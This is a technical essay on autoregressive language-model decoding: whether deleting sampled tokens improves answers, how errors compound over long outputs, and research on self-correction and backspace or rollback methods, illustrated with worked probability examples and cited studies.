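Whether a token like "Sydney" is a mistake that the decoder should fix depends on what the decoder is for. If it is meant to draw a text from the model's own distribution, so that each possible text appears with the probability the model assigns to it, then sampling one token after another does exactly that.

Sampling one token at a time produces an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts, because by the chain rule the probabilities of the separate draws multiply to the probability of the text. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, call this procedure ancestral sampling and note that it is equivalent to drawing the entire text at once. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, and 20 draws are enough to sample one of them with the probability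 the model assigns it. Temperature and top-p change the next-token distributions, but the text is still an exact draw from the resulting distribution over texts.

By this standard, the model should write "Sydney" 24.5% of the time, and deleting it would introduce an error. Suppose a program deletes "Sydney" the first time it comes up and draws again. The probability of Canberra rises to 0.665 + 0.245 × 0.665, or 82.8%. Sydney falls to 6.0%, and Melbourne, which is just as wrong, rises from 9% to 11.2%. A reader who wants the capital of Australia is more likely to get the right answer, but the output no longer follows the model's distribution.

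Keeping every sampled token is therefore a defect only if the goal is something other than a faithful sample. The three common alternatives are a true answer, the most probable whole text, and a text that obeys a rule.

### When the goal is a true answer

A decoder that could delete tokens would still need to know which ones to delete. Let p be the chance that a drawn answer is right. Some checker examines the answer, and if it objects, the program deletes the answer and draws once more. If the checker objects to a share a of the wrong answers and a share b of the right ones, then

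chance of ending with a right answer = p + p(1 − p)(a − b)

For the Australian question, p is 66.5%. A perfect checker (a = 1, b = 0) raises this to 88.8%. A checker that rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones raises it to 77.6%. If the checker rejects right and wrong answers equally often, a − b is zero and deletion leaves the figure at 66.5%.

The factor p(1 − p) also limits the benefit. For a birthday that the model never learned, p is 1/365, and even a perfect checker raises the chance of a right answer only from 0.27% to 0.55%. The program could keep deleting until an answer passed the check, but that would take 365 draws on average, and the knowledge would come from the checker rather than the model.

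### When the goal is the likeliest text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable text. In this example, a text has two parts, an opening and a completion.

| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability of its best completion | Probability of the best whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

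Greedy decoding chooses A because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The most likely text it can then produce has a probability of 0.06, while the text that starts with B is more than six times as likely. The low probabilities of A's completions become visible only after A is in the prefix. A program that could delete A could go back and choose B.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. Say A has ten completions, each with a probability of 0.1, and B has only one. At a temperature of 0.5, the decoder squares the probabilities of the openings and rescales them, so A rises from 60% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The power distribution from the second section squares the probabilities of whole texts instead. Before rescaling, the ten texts that begin with A get a total of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the one that begins with B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so B ends up with 82%. Karan and Du (2025) conclude in *Reasoning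 with Sampling* that low temperature favours openings with many improbable continuations, while the power distribution favours those with a few probable ones.

No shortcut avoids the trap in every case. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the most probable whole text is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof turns a logical formula into a model:

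1. The model writes a random 0 or 1 for each variable in the formula.
2. If these values make the formula true, the model ends the text.
3. If they don't, it adds one of two extra symbols, each with a probability of 50%, and then ends the text.

With three variables, a text that solves the formula has a probability of 1/8, and any other text has a probability of 1/16. A method that always found the most likely text could therefore be used to determine whether a formula has a solution, which is one of the problems in that class. The proof covers the worst case, but an exact search can succeed for particular models.

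*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) searched for a translation model's most likely output for each sentence and found that it was empty for 51.8% of them. Greedy decoding missed the most likely output 73.6% of the time, which is largely why its translations were reasonable. An empty output can be the most likely single text and still be very rare. When *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from translation models, at most a third of the sentences had any empty outputs, and those had only about one each. The remaining probability was spread over a vast number of different translations.

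Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but it is extremely unlikely to occur. These translation models are old and far smaller than current chat models, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose probability is spread over many texts. It also applies to the greedy trap. If the ten completions of A are ten wordings of one claim, the model gives that claim a probability of 60%, and greedy decoding was right to choose A. Deleting A to reach the more likely text would then replace the most probable meaning with a less probable one.

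### When the text must obey a rule

The case for deletion is clearest in computer code, where a program can often detect errors with certainty. Constrained decoding uses such a checker at every step. The decoder sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest and samples from them.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library, wants a function that computes the rank of a matrix. Older versions called it matrix_rank, but version 2.0 has only linalg.matrix_rank. The code so far ends in "torch.", and the model has to complete the name.

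| Function name | Exists in version 2.0? | Probability without the checker | Probability with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The checker made matrix_power, which does something else entirely, almost 300 times as likely as before, when it should have made linalg.matrix_rank the most likely choice. The decoder first draws "matrix", which has a probability of 60.46%. The checker allows this because several valid names start that way. After the underscore, "rank" has a probability of 99.59%, but the checker rejects it only at this point. The decoder can't remove "matrix_", so it has to pick among continuations that share the remaining 0.41%, and "power" is the most probable of them.

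*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a smaller example in which the distortion can be calculated exactly. A model writes three random binary digits, and exactly one of them must be a 1. The valid texts 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the model, so each should come up a third of the time. But the checker allows either digit at the start, so the decoder begins with a 1 half the time and must then write 00. As a result, 100 comes up 50% of the time, and the other two texts 25% each.

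The correct procedure would multiply the probability of each token by the chance that a valid text follows it. After an initial 0, two of the four possible endings are valid, and after an initial 1, only one is. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or two-thirds. The endings are easy to count for three digits, but Pachet and Roy prove that for language models in general, computing these chances exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for a rule as simple as a fixed length.

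AdapTrack estimates probabilities as it decodes and can delete a token when its estimates change. It starts by assuming that every continuation it hasn't examined is valid. When it finds that "rank" is forbidden after "matrix_", it recalculates the probability of "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or 0.91%, and otherwise deletes it and draws a different token. Since the decoder draws "matrix" 60.46% of the time and keeps it in 0.91% of those cases, "matrix" is kept 0.55% of the time overall, which matches its recalculated probability.

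Li and colleagues prove that the texts explored during decoding keep the relative probabilities that the model gives them. The proof doesn't cover unexplored texts, whose validity the program may still overestimate. They tested the method on small coding models of about 7 billion parameters, and these are the shares of tasks the models solved at the first attempt with greedy decoding.

| Task | Model | No checker | Ordinary constrained decoding | AdapTrack |
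|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions, artificial | Qwen2.5 Coder | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Renamed functions, artificial | DeepSeek Coder | 6.0% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| Renamed functions, code from GitHub | Qwen2.5 Coder | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| General programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5 Coder | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| General programming (MBPP) | StarCoder2 | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The first three rows come from tasks that Li and colleagues designed around this trap, using functions whose names got a longer prefix in a new version of the TensorFlow library. On these tasks, going back a short distance was enough. Deletion did better than ordinary constrained decoding in every row, but the benefit is much smaller on general programming, and in the last row the models did best without any checker. Li and colleagues attribute that last result to the checker's limitations, since a program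 that passes its tests ought to have passed the checker too.

### Procedures that resemble deletion

Several common procedures discard tokens without ever removing one from a text that the decoder has settled on.

Beam search keeps several of the most probable prefixes at each step. Keeping just two is enough to escape the greedy trap, because the search holds on to both A and B until their completions show that B is better. But it can't return to a prefix it has dropped. If three openings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a search that keeps two drops the third, even if the third has a completion with a probability of 1 and the others have none above 0.1. In the translation study, widening the search from 10 prefixes to 100 only lowered the share of missed optima from 57.7% to 53.6%, and wide searches produced worse translations because the translations were too short. Meister,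 Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, suggest that beam search instead works well because it favours texts that spread their information evenly.

Speculative decoding looks even more like retraction, since it draws tokens and then rejects some of them. To save time, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model evaluates them all in a single pass. In the version in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a drafted token with probability q under the small model and p under the large one is kept with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to p − q, counting negative differences as zero. Here is the calculation for one token, with the toy model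 as the large model.

| Token | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 50% | 66.5% | 50% | 16.5% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 40% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Melbourne | 10% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 9% |

The program rejects "Sydney" almost four out of every ten times the small model drafts it, but the final text contains "Sydney" exactly as often as it would without the small model. The rejections correct the small model's departures from the large one, not errors of fact, and they happen before a token becomes final. Leviathan and colleagues produced one 38-token sentence with nine passes of the larger model, and sped up an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times.

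Resampling, as used to measure semantic confidence, starts again from the prompt, so it removes a bad token only by discarding the whole answer. If a 500-token answer goes wrong at token 400, resampling also discards the 399 good tokens before it, and their replacements may contain new errors.

A chat model revises in text when it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney. Sorry, that should be Canberra." The correction adds tokens but leaves "Sydney" in the prefix, so everything that follows depends on both words. Backtracking would remove "Sydney" and leave only "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

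One advantage of revision over deletion is that a model can still attend to a wrong approach it has written out and try something else. After a deletion, the network is in the same state as before the draw, so it again has a 24.5% chance of producing "Sydney". The decoder has to keep its own record of what it deleted, as AdapTrack does, or it may repeat the error indefinitely.

### The network, the decoder and the screen

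The usual statement that a language model can't take back a word combines three separate limits.

The network only outputs probabilities for the tokens in its vocabulary, and an ordinary vocabulary has no token that means "delete the last word", though developers can add one and train the network to use it. What the network computes at each position also depends only on the text up to that point, so later tokens can't change it.

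This second restriction makes deletion easy for the decoder. Because no cache entry depends on later tokens, a program can cut the text and the cache at any point and continue from there without recomputing what remains. Standard decoders don't delete tokens because deletion serves no purpose in sampling, and a decoder built for any other purpose would need a rule for when to delete.

Chat services also usually show words as the model produces them, so the user may have already read a word by the time the decoder deletes it. The service could hold back each sentence until the decoder had finished with it, but this would delay the text.

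Someone who says "Sydney" aloud can only add a correction, while someone who types it can delete it before anybody reads it. Li and colleagues took the idea for AdapTrack from programmers, who would erase "matrix_" and start the name again. A chat model's output looks like writing, but the standard decoding loop can only add to it, as in speech. Unlike a decoder, a speaker who says the wrong word usually had the right one in mind and may notice the slip at once. When a decoder draws "Sydney", the network has only assigned probabilities to the possible next words, with "Canberra" the most probable.

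When a model acts as an agent, deleting its tokens can come too late even if nobody has read them. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that can look up accounts and issue credits. A program reads the model's text, turns it into an action and carries it out. If that action credited the wrong account, deleting the tokens afterwards would not reverse the credit.

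## Whether an early error spoils what follows

Once a decoder has drawn "Sydney", every later token depends on it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that autoregressive models are therefore bound to fail in long answers. In his argument, each token has a small chance of going wrong and nothing repairs the mistake, so the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially with its length.

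### LeCun's argument

Imagine all the correct answers to a prompt as a tree that branches wherever two of them continue differently. The model's answer is correct as long as every token stays on the tree. The argument assumes that

1. the chance e of leaving the tree is the same at every token,
2. what happens at one token doesn't affect the chance at another, and
3. an answer that has left the tree never returns to it.

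An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1% and the answer has 500 tokens, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Chance of an error per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.7% |

LeCun accepted that better training lowers e, but did not accept that it could ever remove the problem. He proposed building non-autoregressive models that write just as fluently. He still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). That claim is much broader and could be true even if this argument fails.

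*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion. It solves for the longest task that a model completes at least half the time, which is about ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps. When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, this length rises from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

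Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the three assumptions describe real systems. Independence matters least, because if e is the chance of leaving the tree at a token when all the earlier tokens were fine, the chain rule lets us multiply the chances without assuming independence. The argument does depend on this risk not falling towards zero as the text gets longer.

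Whether an answer can return to the tree depends on what counts as correct. Suppose a model writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Sorry, that should be Canberra." If we are lenient and accept this answer, it was still on the tree at "Sydney", because an answer leaves the tree only when no continuation could make it acceptable. The no-recovery assumption is then true by definition, but e is far smaller than the rate of wrong words. If we are strict and reject the answer because it contains a false statement, e is the rate of wrong words and no correction can help. An e measured by the strict standard therefore cannot show that long answers fail by the lenient one.

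*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts the strict standard. It compares a model's output with a reference text of the same length and assumes that adding tokens to both never brings them closer together. Under that assumption, later text can't undo an error.

### Adding a chance of recovery

Miranda's alternative is a model with two states, on track and off track. At each token, a text that is on track goes off with probability e, and a text that is off track returns with probability r. If qₜ is the chance of being on track after t tokens, then

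qₜ₊₁ = qₜ(1 − e) + (1 − qₜ)r

In the long run q stops changing. Setting qₜ₊₁ = qₜ = q gives qe = (1 − q)r, which says that texts leave the track as often as they return to it. Solving for q gives

q = r/(e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. If a text starts on track, its probability of being on track falls quickly toward this level, because the gap is multiplied by 1 − e − r, or 0.89, at every token. If r is zero, the equation reduces to LeCun's (1 − e)ᵗ.

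| Tokens written | No error anywhere | On track at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 90.9% |

Both columns describe the same model with the same error rate. A student who wants the answer to a mathematics problem needs the final answer to be right, and doesn't mind an earlier error that the model corrected. In a contract or a dosage table, where someone may act on any line, a single uncorrected error can do harm.

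The 91% depends on r, which I assumed to be 0.1 for illustration. If r were 0.001, the long-run share would be only 9%. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, especially systems with a program that rejects invalid steps, but reports no data. Because recovery happens, errors don't only accumulate, but this doesn't establish that long answers are usually right.

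*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits the best-known reply to the writer Gwern, who observed in 2023 that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. In such a case, the chance of error rises and then falls within a single text.

### Whether only a few tokens matter

Arbuzov and colleagues also reject the assumption that every token carries the same risk. In their account, a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, decide whether a text is right, and the rest follow from grammar and context. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct text is roughly

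(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token, and e_non approaches zero as context builds up.

Concentrating the errors in fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a correct text more likely. Suppose 25 of 500 tokens are key, each with a 20% chance of error, and the others are always right. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but the chance of a correct text is 0.8²⁵, or 0.4%, slightly lower than LeCun's figure.

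The decay slows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume it does, arguing that even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. But in the measurement they rely on most, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If that share stays at 9% as the text grows, the decay is still exponential. With a 1% error rate for key tokens and none for the others, a text of 500 tokens would be correct 64% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens 1% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

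### Answering first and explaining afterwards

An early study of chat models gave the worry about early errors some experimental support. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
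- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 flights (none did)

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses questions where a wrong answer would lead the model to make a specific claim that can be checked. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 isn't prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a new session only whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it isn't.

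| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First token was "Yes" or "No" | 98.4% | 95.7% |
| Right answers | 39.9% | 16.6% |
| False claims recognized in a new session | 67.4% | 87.0% |

The order of answer and reasoning matters because a network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Testing whether a large number is prime, or tracing a route through a list of flights, takes more steps than fit into one pass. A model that starts with "No" has to choose that word before it has tested whether the number is prime. The word stays in the prefix, and the most natural continuation is a reason why the number isn't prime. If the reasoning comes first, the model can use the text of each step to compute the next one, and the answer depends on all of them.

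Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated the models' errors on the senators and cut them to at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 hardly helped. Of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong after reasoning step by step, 94.9% contained a false claim that it could identify as false when checked separately. Reasoning first therefore made such errors rarer but did not remove the mechanism behind them.

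The recognition figures may be somewhat too high. Every claim in the second session was false, so a model biased towards answering "no" would have scored well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. GPT-4's accuracy of 16.6% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it was biased towards the wrong answer on these questions. Both models are now old, and current reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer.

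### Training on human text, generating from its own

During pretraining, the network predicts each token from a prefix that people wrote. When it generates, the prefix contains its own tokens, including its mistakes. Researchers call the harm from this mismatch exposure bias. A chess book rarely continues a game after an illegal move, so if a model is trained on chess books, its training data contains few examples of how to continue after making one.

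Imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, has the same problem. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver rarely sees the car drifting off the road, and may not know how to steer back. Let ε be the chance of a wrong step when all the earlier steps were right, and suppose that every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step t of H then costs H − t + 1 steps, so

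expected wrong steps ≤ ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

This bound grows with the square of the length. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for ε = 0.1%.

| Length | Each error affects one step | Each error affects ten steps | Each error affects all later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | at most 1 | at most 5.05 |
| 200 | 0.2 | at most 2 | at most 20.1 |

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies the analysis to text generation, where growth is linear at best, when errors don't accumulate, and quadratic at worst.

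Later work shows that the worst case needn't apply to models trained like language models. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, the one used in pretraining. They bound the error in the probabilities of whole sequences instead of counting wrong choices at single steps. The result depends on how we score a sequence and on the expert:

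- If the total score has a fixed range, such as one point for a right final answer, the guaranteed loss doesn't grow with the length.
- If every step can earn a point, the loss grows only in proportion to the length, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one network for all steps.
- If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return, unless the task meets a further condition similar to being able to recover from a bad step.

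People continue the same text in different ways, so language resembles the case with a random expert. The theory also assumes that the network can copy the expert exactly. In simplified experiments with language generation, Foster and colleagues found that performance depended little on length, though the results were less clear than in their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game.

Small differences between a model and human writers add up over a long text. If the model's log-probabilities differ from the human ones by 0.01 per token on average, a typical 1,000-token text from the model is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable under the model as under the distribution of human text. Long outputs are therefore recognizably unlike human ones, but that doesn't make them false. An original essay that is entirely correct may also be unlike anything in the training data.

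Some failures that look like exposure bias begin in training and would occur even with a perfect prefix. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must work out which arm leads to the endpoint. During training, the correct earlier steps are always in the prefix, so the model can predict each later step by following the only available edge. It never learns to plan the first step, and at test time it picks an arm at random. Because this failure occurs before the model has written any errors, the ability to correct errors later wouldn't address the cause.

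### Errors that remain in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's earlier errors cause new ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn when it answered without reasoning.

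Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error didn't count twice. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a fully correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

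LeCun assumed a constant error rate, but here each error raises the chance of the next, which makes matters worse. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought didn't refer to the earlier answers, and the program removed old chains from the history, so these models may have ignored the errors rather than corrected them. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

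An error can also persist without causing new kinds of error. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a ledger task. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers and copy some text. In 20 runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then replaced one count after step 100 with a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still 10 too high. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count, half of them within one step.

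Without the reminder, the model never recovered in this test. It continued the pattern correctly from a wrong starting point, and nothing in the task prompted it to recount. The counting errors also don't seem to have spread to other parts of the task. In another experiment, blocks of irrelevant text before each step led the model to miscount on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. It made errors in copying the record's code or adding its numbers on 0.58% of the relevant lines, compared with 0.77% without the blocks. These rates are uncertain enough that a moderate increase in copying and addition errors remains possible, and the results come from one small model.

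### Correcting its own errors and other people's

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't produce the right answer, or it may continue from the error even though it can. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes between these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, Llama corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it was in the user's message, but ended the reply without correcting it when it was in Llama's own.

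Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (right final answers after its own error) / (right final answers after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models that don't write a chain of thought was 64.5%, on questions ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

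Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. This table compares how often each model and its reasoning version reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

| Model | Nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

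These models could evidently correct the errors but seldom started to. Tsui traces this to post-training. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two of the three reasoning datasets he examined it contains 30 to 170. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly about mathematics and fewer than 2% of the examples were.

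The 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models overlook errors in normal use, because the errors were planted and many were ones the model would never have made. The two conditions also differ in more than who made the error, since a model is expected to reply to a user's message but to stop after completing its own answer. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The rest may be errors that the models couldn't recognize, whether presented as their own or as the user's.

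### Reasoning models that change course

Reasoning models often write "wait" without being prompted to. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether this lets them recover from errors. They took correct chains of thought from nine open models, cut each one off at five different points, and altered the text there in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted the problems it still got right at least five times.

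In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly across mathematics, science and logic. Even after five successive wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time. Recovery was worse when the change came early, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. When it continued chains begun by a stronger model, it recovered about 67% of the time, whereas the 32-billion-parameter QwQ recovered about 97% of the time when continuing the small model's chains. Recovery therefore depended mostly on which model continued the text.

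Expressing doubt seems to help a model recover from changes to its reasoning. Normally 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply just after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the chain in a more assertive style, only about 8% of the following sentences expressed doubt, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change, including wrong steps. The paraphrase may have altered more than the level of doubt, so this evidence is only suggestive.

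Recovery also takes extra tokens. After a wrong step, chains became 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models. In the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, they became almost five times as long, but that model wrote far more after every kind of change, even a harmless one.

Two other benchmarks give less favourable results. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step lowered the accuracy of most models by 3.7% to 11.4%, but didn't affect Qwen3-235B-A22B. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more than smaller ones. Von Recum and colleagues made recovery easier by keeping the correct reasoning before the altered step and using only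 problems that all nine models had already solved.

A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without correcting the error in writing. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that often give a correct final answer despite a corrupted chain of thought. A model can also write "wait" without correcting anything. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before the probability of the right answer jumps, when the model is reconsidering its approach, from one after the jump, when it is only checking or restating a solution.

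Reasoning models very often check an answer they have already reached. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and compared each possible answer in a chain with the next. Over 90% of the time, the model confirmed its earlier answer. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of cases. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

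These figures understate how much models revise. When the first answer is right, there is nothing to correct. If 80% of first answers were right and 83% of final ones, the model would have fixed a net 3 of every 20 wrong answers, or 15%. Kang and colleagues also start counting at the first complete answer, so their figures leave out any mistakes a model corrects before reaching an answer.

Still, their results and Tsui's suggest that models recover from planted errors much more easily than from their own. A planted error usually conflicts with the reasoning before it and with what the model would have written. An unlucky draw is similar. If a model gives "Canberra" the highest probability but happens to sample "Sydney", it will probably produce "Canberra" if it works through the question again. But if it has learned a misconception and gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%, it will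 usually produce the same answer again, even after writing "wait".

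## Methods that delete or replace generated tokens

When a reasoning model writes "wait" and corrects itself, the error stays in the prefix. Several teams have built models and decoders that remove the error. Their methods differ in how much text they remove, and in whether they remove it from the model's context or only hide it from the user, in which case every later token still depends on it.

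| Method | What it removes | Does the removed text still affect later tokens? | What triggers the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backspace | The last token | No | The model produces a backspace |
| Step rollback | The last step of reasoning | No | The model produces a backtrack token |
| Verifier with backtracking | The last few tokens | No | A separate classifier rejects the text |
| Resampling | A recent token, which it replaces | No | A replacement fits the next token better |
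| Remasking | Any token | No | A rule in the sampler, such as low probability |
| Entropy-based erasure | A segment of fixed length | No | The next-token distributions are too spread out |
| Reset | The whole answer so far | Yes | The model produces a reset token |
| Backtrack by X | The last X tokens | Yes | The model produces a token that specifies X |

### A backspace token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) added a backspace token to the vocabulary of Llama 2 (7B). When the decoder samples it, the program removes the token before it from the text and that token's entry from the key-value cache.

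Suppose the toy model follows "Sydney" or "Melbourne" with a backspace 80% of the time, and "Canberra" 5% of the time. After each backspace, it draws again from the same distribution. The final answer is then Canberra 90.4% of the time instead of 66.5%, Sydney 7.0% instead of 24.5%, and Melbourne 2.6% instead of 9%. The decoder deletes about 30% of its draws, so it needs 1.4 draws on average to get an answer it keeps. This works only if the network can detect that "Sydney" is a mistake after drawing it. It has one more chance to do so, because it processes "Sydney" before choosing between a backspace and the next word.

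Appending a token or deleting the last one takes an autoregressive model little computation, because neither edit changes the cache entries for the other tokens. Replacing a word in the middle takes much more. If a program changes token 400 of a 1,000-token text, the network has to recompute the entries for the 600 later tokens.

The new token also needs a new training objective, because the ordinary loss doesn't cover what the network does after its own mistakes. Cundy and Ermon treat writing as a series of actions, each of which adds a token or deletes the last one. Let p be how often a particular partial text and next action occur together in human data, and q how often they occur when the model writes. (Both give less weight to later steps.) The objective is a chi-squared divergence between the human data and an equal mixture of human and model text, which works out as

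penalty = Σ (p − q)² / (2(p + q))

If the model reaches some partial text 2% of the time (q = 0.02) and people never write it (p = 0), the penalty is 0.01. Continuing from that text adds more penalties of this kind, while a backspace returns the model to text that people do write.

Estimating q requires texts generated by the model, which the training program stores and reuses to save time. Human text contains no backspaces, so the program occasionally inserts a random token followed by a backspace into a training text to show the model what a backspace does.

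On arithmetic problems in unusual number bases, the resulting model did better than models trained with the ordinary loss. When Cundy and Ermon gave it four partial solutions with wrong digits, it deleted digits in every case but didn't always reach the right answer. For general text, they used MAUVE, which scores how closely a model's texts resemble human ones.

| Training | MAUVE (higher is better) |
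|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.85 |
| Ordinary loss, with backspace | 0.84 |
| Ordinary loss, with a penalty for repetition | 0.89 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 |

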